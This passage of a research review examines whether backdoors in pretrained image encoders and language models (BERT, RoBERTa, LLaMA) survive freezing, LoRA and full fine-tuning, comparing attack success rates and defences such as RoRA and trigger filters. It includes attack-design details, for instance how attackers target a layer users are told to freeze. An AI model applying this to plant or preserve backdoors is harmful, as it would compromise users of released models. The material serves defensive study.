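Standard tests of encoder backdoors keep the encoder frozen. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), for example, freezes each encoder after pretraining and trains a linear classifier on it. A high attack success rate in such a study is only weak evidence that the backdoor would still work after a user trains all the weights.

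There seem to be no direct tests of a frozen, backdoored DINOv2, a widely used recent encoder. Jin and colleagues tested their attack on DINOv2 but fine-tuned all its weights, and the flip rate was about 40% on both the tissue images and the aerial scenes. A BadEncoder-style backdoor should survive in a frozen DINOv2, because the frozen-feature mechanism doesn't depend on the type of encoder. Whether Jin and colleagues' attack would survive is harder to predict, because they designed it to become active during fine-tuning, which a frozen encoder doesn't undergo.

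### Freezing only some of the layers

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed the Latent attack for users who freeze only the early layers. The attacker chooses a layer, K_t, and makes its output for triggered images resemble its output for images of the target class.

If the user freezes at least the first K_t layers, the remaining layers receive almost the same input for a triggered image as for a real image of the target class, so they will treat the two alike however the user trains them. If the user trains any of the first K_t layers, the two inputs may no longer be similar.

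Yao and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer face-recognition network with a backdoor at layer 14. With 14 or 15 layers frozen, the attack success rate was 100%. When training included any layer before the 14th, the rate fell to 0%. (Jin and colleagues cite this result as a fall from 99% to 0%.) The number of frozen layers therefore acts as a threshold, at least for this attack, whereas the learning rate and the number of epochs usually have a more gradual effect.

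A backdoor's target class doesn't need to exist in the released model. In one test, Yao and colleagues used their own smartphone photographs of American stop signs to plant a backdoor in a network that classified German traffic signs. Then, acting as a user, they adapted the network to American signs, and it classified every triggered image as a stop sign. Checking the released model's labels could not have revealed the backdoor, because "American stop sign" was not among them.

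The attack can still noticeably reduce clean accuracy. On the face-recognition task, the adapted model had 91.8% clean accuracy, compared with 97.4% when the starting network had no backdoor. On the other three tasks, the backdoor did not reduce clean accuracy.

Users don't know K_t, and the attacker can influence how many layers they freeze because released models often come with instructions on this. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested training only the last layer. But Yao and colleagues could not place an effective backdoor much earlier than the last few layers. They attribute this to the very large outputs of the early layers, which make the matching difficult, and expect that an attacker with more data and computing power might manage it. Training a few more layers than the instructions recommend would have stopped the attacks they built, but might not stop a stronger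 one.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, training more layers on a fixed amount of data also lowered clean accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. They suggest that users simulate the attack on their own copy of the model to find the earliest layer where it works, then train from that layer onwards.

### Can a new classifier clean the model?

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested whether retraining only the last layer removes a backdoor that image classifiers had learned from poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They retrained the models on clean images for the same task, so the results apply only indirectly to users who adapt a model to a new task.

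Retraining the last layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for all four attacks when the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of the original data, but it had no effect when the attacker had poisoned 1% or less. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Weights trained on clean data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Classifier only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
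| All weights | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| All weights, starting from a random classifier | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Encoder only, with a fixed random classifier | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Min and colleagues attribute this to where the encoder places the triggered images. In their plots, heavy poisoning put these images in a separate cluster. The link between that cluster and the target label is then in the classifier, so retraining the classifier can break it. With light poisoning, the triggered images were mixed in with real members of the target class, so no classifier could easily separate the two.

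Plots that reduce hundreds of dimensions to two can mislead, but the last row of the table supports the explanation. With a fixed random classifier, the encoder had to rearrange its representations to fit, which removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about three points.

The explanation also fits BadEncoder, which is designed to place triggered images next to a member of the target class. It may also help explain why heavily poisoned backdoors disappeared sooner under Li and colleagues' repeated updates. Heavy poisoning may have put the triggered images in a separate cluster, which later training could relabel more easily. Li and colleagues did not examine the representations, so this is only a possibility.

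### What freezing saves and what it costs

Freezing the encoder saves a great deal of computation. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) froze a DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion parameters and trained a classifier with about 2.1 million, or 0.03% as many. A user can also compute each image's representation once and reuse it in every epoch. The practice is still common. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares 24 frozen encoders, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on detecting fake faces shown to a camera.

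Fully training a small encoder like the one Sha and colleagues used takes only seconds per epoch, so freezing it saves little time. Fully training an encoder with billions of parameters may take more compute than a user has, and it risks overfitting if the user has few images.

Freezing the encoder preserves both its useful general features and any backdoor. Training the classifier first and then the whole model may have the same problem. This method distorts the features less than ordinary full fine-tuning because the classifier already fits the data when the encoder starts to train, so the errors are small and the encoder changes little. Min and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their experiments, which used a random classifier. Training the classifier first might therefore preserve more of a backdoor than ordinary full fine-tuning does, which would be easy to test directly.

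A user who wants to keep the encoder frozen can try to repair it first. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, copy the network and reorder the copy's neurons without changing its outputs. They then use clean images to train a curved path between the two sets of weights. Networks near the middle of the path handle clean images fairly well but respond much less to the trigger, and a second path back towards the original recovers the lost accuracy. The method needs only a small clean dataset, which can be unlabelled if the encoder was trained without labels, but the user has to be able to run the encoder's original training procedure.

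Another option is to leave the encoder unchanged and check each input for a trigger. Chen and colleagues compare the suspect encoder's representation of an image with those from trusted encoders such as DINOv2. If the suspect encoder represents a picture of a dog as a truck and the others do not, the image probably contains a trigger. Each image must pass through at least two encoders, which uses up some of the computation that freezing saved, and the trusted encoders must be clean. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) uses only the input and the suspect encoder, so it needs no trusted encoders.

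## Does low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keep backdoors that full fine-tuning removes?

LoRA usually does keep them, at least in text classifiers. Like a frozen encoder, it leaves the released weights unchanged, but it adds a trained correction to some of them, which could in principle cancel a backdoor. Ordinary LoRA has rarely done so in tests. Full fine-tuning removes more, but the amount varies too much for users to rely on it.

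### The main comparison

Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B on surrogate data until every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%, then trained the models on the user's clean data with either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA. Each cell gives the final ASR under full fine-tuning, then under LoRA.

| Model and trigger | SST-2 (film reviews) | CR (customer reviews) | CoLA (grammar) |
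|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 78% / 100% | 43% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| BERT, sentence | 68% / 100% | 28% / 84% | 100% / 100% |
| BERT, sentence structure | 68% / 79% | 89% / 97% | 24% / 16% |
| RoBERTa, word | 14% / 100% | 46% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9% / 87% | 20% / 99% | 98% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence structure | 58% / 71% | 83% / 94% | 30% / 35% |
| LLaMA, word | 34% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
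| LLaMA, sentence | 14% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence structure | 47% / 71% | 91% / 97% | 61% / 75% |

Before rounding, the attack success rate was higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in 23 of the 27 comparisons, equal in three and lower in one. The average gap was 46 percentage points on SST-2 and 30 on CR. It was under 2 points on CoLA, but the CoLA figures are hard to interpret because the target label may be correct for some triggered sentences.

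LoRA learned the new task about as well as full fine-tuning did, so poor learning doesn't explain the gap. On SST-2 and CR, clean accuracy under LoRA was never more than about 3 points lower, and for LLaMA on SST-2 it was 1 to 4 points higher. Zhao and colleagues used different learning rates for different methods, which might explain part of the gap.

Full fine-tuning affects backdoors less predictably than LoRA does. With the word trigger, BERT lost more of its backdoor on CR than on SST-2, while LLaMA lost two-thirds of its backdoor on SST-2 and almost none on CR. So neither the model nor the dataset alone predicts the result. The tables give one figure for each case and don't show how much results vary between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

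Two other 7-billion-parameter models differed just as much. With a word trigger on SST-2, full fine-tuning left an ASR of 33% in MPT but 99% in Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA. LoRA left 100% in both. When Zhao and colleagues planted both the word and sentence triggers in BERT, full fine-tuning left an ASR of 95%, compared with 78% for the word trigger alone and 68% for the sentence trigger alone.

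The gap can also disappear if the attacker already has the user's dataset. For example, LLaMA's sentence trigger then kept an ASR above 99% on SST-2 under both methods. But the gap remained on AG's News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, where the attacker also had the user's data. BERT's two inserted triggers kept an ASR of about 46% to 48% under full fine-tuning and over 99% under LoRA.

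### One set of measurements, printed twice

Luong and Chen print a similar table for the word and sentence triggers, but they reused the earlier paper's ASR figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA, so the table isn't a replication. All 36 of those figures match the earlier paper to two decimals.

Some of the copied figures also come from the wrong setting. Luong and Chen assume an attacker with surrogate data, but their LoRA baselines for LLaMA in a later table match the earlier results for an attacker who had the user's own dataset. So do several LLaMA results for other defences. This doesn't change the conclusion about LoRA, whose ASR is 100% in both settings, but it makes the comparison with those other defences less reliable.

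Luong and Chen add one independent check on ordinary LoRA. They trained their own LLaMA on SST-2 with a word trigger and multiplied the finished LoRA correction by different amounts. The ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate multiples. The evidence for ordinary LoRA therefore consists of one broad study and this one check.

### Variants of LoRA

Luong and Chen also ran three variants of LoRA themselves. PiSSA initializes the two thin matrices with the strongest components of the released weight matrix and trains them, while the rest of the weight matrix stays frozen. DoRA splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies the low-rank correction to the direction. OLoRA starts with matrices whose columns or rows are at right angles to each other. The table shows the ASR for the word trigger.

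| Model and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | PiSSA | DoRA | OLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 78% | 100% | 43% | 56% | 35% |
| BERT, CR | 43% | 93% | 83% | 99% | 88% |
| BERT, CoLA | 100% | 100% | 58% | 64% | 57% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 14% | 100% | 85% | 66% | 72% |
| LLaMA, SST-2 | 34% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% |

On SST-2 with BERT, all three variants removed more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning did, so training a small number of parameters doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives. But these cases are unusual. For the sentence trigger, the variants left an ASR above 94% in 25 of 27 tests. The other two tests both used OLoRA, which left an ASR of 55% for RoBERTa on CR and 85% for LLaMA on CoLA.

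The comparison with ordinary LoRA is also not quite fair, because the variants' figures are the best of several runs on models that Luong and Chen poisoned, while the LoRA figures come from someone else's models. Running ordinary LoRA on the same poisoned models would show how much of the difference comes from the variants.

Fine-tuning may teach a model a lot about a new task while barely disturbing its backdoor. In one of these runs, the LLaMA with the sentence trigger initially classified only 50% of SST-2 reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing. PiSSA raised its accuracy to 94.5% and left the ASR at 100%.

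### Why another study finds LoRA more robust

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning. But its experiments start with a clean model and poison the fine-tuning data, so they test whether LoRA learns a new backdoor, not whether it removes an inherited one.

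The experiments used BERT-large on six classification tasks, with five runs each, and measured accuracy on triggered inputs, so a higher figure means a weaker backdoor. LoRA's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher than full fine-tuning's on some datasets, including SST-2, and about the same on CoLA. The advantage also depended on the attack. With a trigger based on writing style, accuracy was 86% under LoRA and 75% under full fine-tuning. With a trigger in the task instructions, the figures were 53% and 51%, so LoRA gave almost no extra protection.

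The learning rate probably doesn't explain LoRA's advantage here. At its default rank, LoRA used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, which should have helped it learn the backdoor.

The evidence on generative models is more limited. On Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, three attacks had success rates of 85% to 89% under LoRA and 87% to 93% under full fine-tuning. The exact percentages all match whole numbers out of 99, so the differences between the two methods are probably six, four and two test prompts.

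*SCOUT* (2025), which studies a defence for language models, also finds a higher ASR under full fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data are poisoned. It describes this as greater backdoor "persistence", but the backdoor enters during fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether an existing backdoor would survive it.

#### Learning less and forgetting less

Both results can follow from the same property. For a layer with input z and error signal δ, the inner product of a clean and a triggered example's gradients is (z · z′)(δ · δ′) under full fine-tuning. LoRA starts with B at zero, so only B receives a gradient at first, and the inner product becomes

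(α/r)² (Az · Az′)(δ · δ′)

Liang and colleagues derive a similar expression for very wide networks. The matrix A compresses the layer's input to r numbers, and the entries of A start small. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, r = 8 and α = 16, the usual starting values make this product, on average, about 1% as large as under full fine-tuning.

The formula applies to poisoned and clean examples alike, so under LoRA a poisoned example does less to plant a backdoor and a clean example does less to erode one. The 1% figure holds only for a plain gradient step at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning. Users can compensate with a higher learning rate, and Adam's rescaling of the gradients also makes up some of the difference.

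LoRA can also preserve more of a model's ordinary abilities than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained language models on code or mathematics and tested how well they kept their earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, models scored 0.509 on those tests with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. On mathematics, the scores were much closer, at 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning, so the benefit depends on the data and the rank.

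*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. This suggests that LoRA might remove some inherited backdoors at a high enough learning rate, though the model might also lose useful abilities. To test this, a researcher could adapt the same poisoned model with both methods at a range of learning rates and compare the attack success rates where clean accuracy is equal.

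A high learning rate also weakens LoRA's resistance to new backdoors. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), six LoRA runs at such rates planted backdoors with an attack success rate of 100%, but the agents then completed only 0% to 8% of their normal tasks.

### Rank and the lifespan of a backdoor

Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, measured both effects in one experiment. They studied federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the changes. A few malicious clients plant a backdoor and then leave, while the others continue training on clean data. The backdoor enters during adaptation instead of being inherited from the pretrained model, but the question is still whether later clean training removes it.

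Vuillod and colleagues adapted a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to satellite images (EuroSAT) over 1,500 rounds of averaging. They repeated the experiment on two other image datasets. They define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its ASR stays above 60%. The table gives lifespans after an attack that lasted 200 rounds.

| Weights trained | EuroSAT | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
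|---|---|---|---|
| All | 330 | 365 | 90 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 767 | 699 | 200 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 960 | 887 | 203 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | more than 1,500 | 986 | 230 |

The lower the rank, the longer the backdoor lasted on all three datasets. (The paper is not consistent about when the count starts. A lifespan above 1,500 suggests the beginning of training, while 90 rounds after a 200-round attack suggests the end of the attack. The order within each column is the same either way.)

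When the attack lasted only 30 rounds, the order of the LoRA models reversed. Lower-rank models learned the backdoor more slowly, so the ASR at the end of the attack was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. These modest differences had a large effect on how long the backdoor lasted. For an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger, the lifespan was 400 rounds at rank 32 and only 90 at rank 8.

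In a separate test with full fine-tuning, lengthening the attack from 40 to 100 rounds raised the ASR only from 93.5% to 99.8% but more than tripled the backdoor's lifespan. Backdoors with similarly high ASRs can therefore differ widely in how long they last, which fits the idea of backdoor strength. A released model is more like the long attack, because its attacker can train until the backdoor is strong.

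Vuillod and colleagues trained all the models at the same learning rate, and all reached about 97% clean accuracy. After round 500, by their measure, the rank-2 model's weights changed about one-fiftieth as much as those of the model trained without LoRA. They conclude that lower ranks slow the overwriting of the backdoor. A higher learning rate for the low-rank models might have narrowed the gap, but they did not compare the ranks with the rate tuned separately for each.

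How long a backdoor survives LoRA also depends on which matrices LoRA adapts. In the main experiments, it adapted two matrices in each attention block. When Vuillod and colleagues also applied it to the layers between the attention blocks, it trained about six times as many parameters, and the backdoors had shorter lifespans, closer to those under full fine-tuning. Knowing only that a model was trained with LoRA is therefore not enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive.

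They also shortened the backdoor's lifespan by resetting 1% of the LoRA parameters to their starting values every five rounds. Clean training then removed the rank-2 backdoor within a few hundred rounds, and accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points. A reset could erase part of this backdoor because the malicious clients in the federated experiment had trained it into the LoRA matrices. Resetting is less promising against an inherited backdoor, because the starting values are then those of the poisoned model.

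### Larger models and other architectures

The direct comparisons of inherited backdoors cover only text classification, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Newer work on agents doesn't yet show whether the findings extend further. The main removal results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* cover only full-weight training, although some of the original backdoors were planted with LoRA. For image encoders, Jin and colleagues ran one LoRA test, on a small ResNet-18, and warn that it is not evidence about parameter-efficient methods in general.

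### Using persistence to detect triggers

A user can also use a backdoor's persistence through training to detect inputs that contain its trigger. Zhao and colleagues copy the suspect model and train the copy on the user's examples with random labels. The copy then has low confidence on clean inputs but still has high confidence on inputs with the trigger. The user rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold.

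For LLaMA adapted with LoRA on SST-2, this cut the word trigger's ASR from 100% to 0% and lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 95%. It worked less well on the sentence-structure trigger, where the ASR fell from 71% to 29%. For BERT with the sentence trigger, the ASR fell to 18%, but clean accuracy dropped by 6 points because the filter rejected some clean inputs.

The second copy can be trained with full fine-tuning instead of a parameter-efficient method. In a test on BERT with the word trigger, 4% of attacks succeeded when the copy was trained with full fine-tuning, compared with 15% when it was trained with LoRA. So full fine-tuning on random labels left the backdoor strong enough to detect. However, the filter doesn't change the user's model, so the backdoor is still there when someone runs the model without the filter.

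## Why can a low-rank update leave a backdoor in place?

Luong and Chen argue that a backdoor survives LoRA because the finished update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions, not because LoRA trains too few parameters to overwrite it, which is a common explanation. They prove that a strong, well-aimed low-rank update can defeat a backdoor in a simple model, and they show that scaling up an ordinary LoRA update can do so in a real one. But they don't measure the updates that full fine-tuning makes, so they can't say how much of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from weakness and how much from low rank.

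### Rank and strength

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another by rotating it, stretching or shrinking it along perpendicular directions, and rotating the result. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, written σ, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

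Low rank limits how many directions an update can affect, but not how strongly it affects them. A matrix that multiplies one direction by 50 and maps all the others to zero has a rank of 1 and a spectral norm of 50. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that multiplies every direction by 0.01 has a rank of 1,000 but a spectral norm of 0.01.

A rank-1 update is enough to remove a simple trigger from a single linear layer. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed vector t, of length 1, to the layer's input. Adding the rank-1 update −Wttᵀ to the layer's weights W removes the effect of t on the output, because (W − Wttᵀ)t = 0. A real trigger may affect many layers in ways that vary with the input, so removing it may take more than a rank-1 update to one layer. Still, the main difficulty is that t can't be identified from clean data, so training on such data isn't particularly likely to produce this update.

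### Cancelling the trigger or outvoting it

An update can defeat a backdoor by canceling the trigger's effect or by outweighing it. In the toy classifier, training could move the trigger's weight from −6 to 0, or raise the ordinary feature's weight enough to outweigh the trigger.

Luong and Chen call these direct cancellation and task dominance. They analyse only task dominance, since cancellation usually requires some way of finding the trigger. With LoRA, the frozen weights still contain the backdoor in both cases, so detaching the LoRA correction reactivates it.

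### How strong does the update have to be?

Luong and Chen's theorem is about a linear classifier with released weights W_pre. The user adds the LoRA update, ΔW = BA, to these weights with a scale s, which is normally α/r. All inputs have length 1. The triggered margin is the correct label's score minus the target label's score on a triggered input, so the backdoor fails when this margin is above zero. According to the theorem, that happens whenever s is greater than

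s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff)(σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ_pre and σ_Δ are the spectral norms of W_pre and ΔW.
- ρ_bd is how hard the released weights push a triggered input towards the target label, as a fraction of the hardest push that σ_pre allows.
- ρ_eff is how hard the update is guaranteed to push a triggered input towards the correct label, as a fraction of the hardest push that σ_Δ allows. It equals ρ_cl − ρ_tr, where ρ_cl is the update's minimum push on the clean input and ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change that push.

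If ρ_eff is zero or negative, the theorem gives no guarantee at any scale.

As an invented example, let σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.4 and ρ_eff = 0.4. If we leave out a constant that multiplies every term, the released weights contribute −0.4 × 10 = −4 to the triggered margin. The update contributes at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for each unit of the scale s, so it takes a scale of 20 to guarantee that the margin reaches zero. Luong and Chen trained BERT and RoBERTa with a scale of 2 and LLaMA with a scale of 1. At a scale of 2, the margin in the example could still be −3.6.

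#### A gap in the proof

The published proof uses an inequality that its assumptions don't support. The theorem assumes that the released weights contribute at most −ρ_bd σ_pre to the triggered margin (again leaving out the constant), so the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd σ_pre. The proof cites this assumption to guarantee that the update outweighs the backdoor, but that step requires the backdoor's strength to be at most ρ_bd σ_pre.

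In the example, a backdoor that contributes −8 satisfies the assumption, because −8 is below −4. But at a scale of 25, above the supposed threshold of 20, the update might contribute only 5, leaving the margin at −3 and the backdoor working.

The result holds if the assumption is changed to an equality, so that ρ_bd is the backdoor's actual strength. It also holds for any backdoor if ρ_bd is set to 1, because the released weights can't amplify an input by more than their spectral norm. In the example, setting ρ_bd to 1 raises the threshold from 20 to 50. The corrected threshold is still only a sufficient condition, so a backdoor may fail at a lower scale.

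### Are real LoRA updates weak and badly aimed?

Luong and Chen's measurements support the claim that the low-rank update is weak. Across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa, its largest singular value was far smaller than that of the released weights.

Scaling up LLaMA's LoRA update after training barely changed the word trigger's attack success rate (ASR) at first, but reduced it sharply once the scale was large enough. At a scale of 128, clean accuracy had also fallen.

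The theorem predicts a sharp drop, but this is a loose test of it. Luong and Chen don't measure ρ_bd, ρ_cl or ρ_tr, so they can't check whether the drop came at the predicted scale. Almost any update will overwhelm the released weights if the user scales it up enough. The theorem also applies only to a single linear layer, while LLaMA has many layers with nonlinear functions between them.

The evidence that the update misses the directions the trigger uses is weaker. Luong and Chen compared the update's leading direction with the 32 leading directions of the released weights and found a low but nonzero similarity. However, in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the width of BERT-large, even a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the closest of 32 perpendicular directions. The trigger also doesn't necessarily use the leading directions of the released weights.

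They also suggest that the poisoned model learns little about the clean task during LoRA fine-tuning because it can already do most of it. Before any fine-tuning on the user's data, their BERT model backdoored with the word trigger classified 76% of SST-2 reviews and 86% of CR reviews correctly. This doesn't explain the results for LLaMA, which started at about chance on SST-2 and still kept its backdoor when it learned the task through PiSSA.

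### RoRA, a stronger and better-aimed update

Luong and Chen use their analysis to design Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), which makes three changes to LoRA:

- **Dropout on the released weights.** During training, RoRA randomly switches off 10% of the released weights' contribution, so the update has to do more of the clean task itself. This should raise ρ_cl.
- **An orthogonality penalty.** RoRA penalises updates that overlap with the directions of the released weights, in order to lower ρ_tr.
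- **Rescaling after training.** In the top three layers, RoRA sets s to σ_pre / σ_Δ, which makes the update's spectral norm equal to that of the released weights.

In the invented example, the rescaling rule gives s = 10 / 0.5 = 20. This value just reaches the threshold if ρ_bd is exactly 0.4, but is well below the 50 needed to cover every possible backdoor. The rule is enough in general only if ρ_eff is close to 1. Luong and Chen assume their regularization achieves this but don't measure it.

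RoRA nevertheless worked well in most tests. For LLaMA on SST-2, it cut the word trigger's ASR from 100% to 2.3%. Its clean accuracy was 94%, compared with 96% for LoRA. The ASR ranged from 1% to 17% across three models, two triggers and the two review datasets. These figures are the best of several runs. Both triggers insert text, so it is unclear how RoRA would handle a trigger based on sentence structure.

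The next table shows the ASR on SST-2 when Luong and Chen used only some of the changes.

| Method | RoBERTa, word | RoBERTa, sentence | LLaMA, word | LLaMA, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Dropout only | 10% | 66% | 23% | 13% |
| Orthogonality penalty only | 13% | 94% | 77% | 98% |
| All three changes | 6% | 17% | 2% | 12% |

Dropout accounted for most of the effect in three of the four cases. The penalty alone had almost no effect on the sentence trigger. The table has no row for rescaling alone, or for the other two changes without it, so it is hard to judge how much the extra strength, which is central to the theory, contributed.

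Dropout may also work because switching off part of the released model creates errors on clean data that the model could otherwise handle, which gives training more to correct. In the toy classifier, a backdoor that interferes with clean inputs has the same effect.

The orthogonality penalty, as published, can reduce to ordinary weight decay. The penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where the columns of U and V are the singular directions of the released weights W_pre. If W_pre is square and full rank, these directions span the whole space, and the penalty equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which shrinks the update without steering it away from anything. The penalty can steer the update only if U and V contain just some of the directions, such as the strongest ones, and the formula doesn't specify this.

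RoRA is also sensitive to its settings. With 5% dropout instead of 10%, the ASR for LLaMA was 54%. With 30% dropout, the ASR rose sharply and clean accuracy fell to 89%. Raising α to 128 during training left RoBERTa with an ASR of 69%, compared with about 10% or less for values between 16 and 64. A user couldn't tune these settings by measuring the ASR without knowing the trigger.

Combining RoRA with other LoRA variants gave mixed results. With PiSSA, it lowered the sentence trigger's ASR from 97% to 32% for RoBERTa on SST-2, but only from 99% to 94% for LLaMA on CR.

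### How LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights

If LoRA keeps backdoors because its updates are weak, full fine-tuning should produce stronger updates. Luong and Chen don't test this. *LoRA-One* (2025) reports that when a clean T5 model was fully fine-tuned on SST-2, the singular values of the weight change were much smaller than those of the pretrained weights in every layer. An update can therefore be weak relative to the pretrained weights without being low-rank, and weakness in this sense doesn't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.

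Full training and LoRA differ more clearly in how many directions they change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* analysed a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 during full training on code. Capturing 90% of the variance in the weight changes took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA update has. But adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar pattern of singular values, so many of these directions may not matter for the new task. Small changes in many directions may still disturb a backdoor, even if none is aimed at it.

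*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also found that LoRA often adds "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions that resemble none of the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the existing directions, and its ten strongest directions almost never included intruders.

Intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced the damage to the model's original language modelling by a third and hardly changed its accuracy on mathematics. Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting.

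LoRA updates can thus be strong enough to damage ordinary abilities. This is compatible with Luong and Chen's measurements if a matrix's largest singular value is far above its tenth, because an intruder could then be among the ten strongest directions but still much weaker than the first. Training settings also matter. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) derives an exact condition for when a low-rank update creates a new outlying singular value. The condition depends on the update's strength and its overlap with the pretrained directions, which are the two properties RoRA is designed to control.

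#### The same constraint, used to prevent forgetting

RoRA keeps its update away from the pretrained directions to forget a backdoor, but other methods use similar constraints to prevent forgetting. *OPLoRA* (2025) makes the update orthogonal to the strongest pretrained directions to avoid disturbing existing knowledge. *SDC-LoRA* (2026) shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along those directions and reports less forgetting on tests of general knowledge.

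An orthogonal update mostly preserves whatever is stored in the strongest directions, which could include a backdoor. The update can still override the backdoor, but only if it is strong enough. This fits the ablation results for the sentence trigger, where the penalty alone left the ASR above 90% and all three changes together brought it below 20%.

A strong update that is orthogonal to the pretrained directions is almost exactly an intruder dimension. RoRA may therefore damage abilities that the user's task doesn't test. Luong and Chen report accuracy only on that task, so their results wouldn't show such damage.

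#### Strength in other studies of forgetting

Theory and experiments on ordinary forgetting also suggest that the size of the update matters. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, study a simplified model of attention and find evidence of an abrupt change from remembering to forgetting as the update grows. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) caps the update's singular values and finds that the model keeps more of its earlier knowledge.

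Ordinary LoRA still causes a good deal of forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), performance on the original domain dropped substantially under plain LoRA, and a penalty on changes to important weights recovered about 4 percentage points. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA correction into the weights before the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it fell most at the lowest ranks. A backdoor might likewise fade faster when a user adapts a model with LoRA several times, but these experiments did not include one.

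### Separating rank from size

The rank r doesn't appear in the formula for s*, but it can affect σ_Δ and ρ_eff, which do. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that low rank itself makes a LoRA update grow more slowly than a full fine-tuning update, assuming that gradients are random and both methods use the same learning rate. With LoRA's usual starting values and a scale of 1, the mean square of the update's entries grows about r/m times as fast, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. For r = 8 and m = 4,096, this makes a typical entry about 1/23 as large. Raising the rank to 32 would double its size.

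They also show that a user can enlarge the update without changing its rank by adjusting the learning rate, the scale or the starting values. They attribute PiSSA's faster learning to larger updates. However, size does not seem to be the only thing that determines whether a backdoor survives. PiSSA removed more of the backdoor than ordinary LoRA did for the word trigger in BERT, but in most other tests the backdoor stayed largely intact.

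*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) argues that LoRA makes smaller updates because it approximates the full update with only its r largest singular values. Dropping the rest reduces the update's overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, but not its spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. For example, a full update with one singular value of 1 and 400 of 0.2 has an overall size of about 4.1 and a spectral norm of 1. Keeping only the largest singular value reduces the overall size to 1 but leaves the spectral norm at 1. Cutting the rank would therefore not explain the small spectral norms that Luong and Chen measured.

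Experiments that vary the rank often also change the scale. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) used LoRA to train image models on a series of tasks. The models lost 8.6% accuracy on earlier tasks at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16, which Steele describes as approximately independent of rank. But α was fixed at 16, so the scale α/r fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* set α to twice the rank, which kept the scale at 2, and found more forgetting at higher ranks. Steele attributes the disagreement to how similar the tasks were, but the difference in scale could also explain it.

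Luong and Chen's own test of rank has the same problem. It also used RoRA, which rescales the update afterwards, so it provides little evidence about ordinary LoRA.

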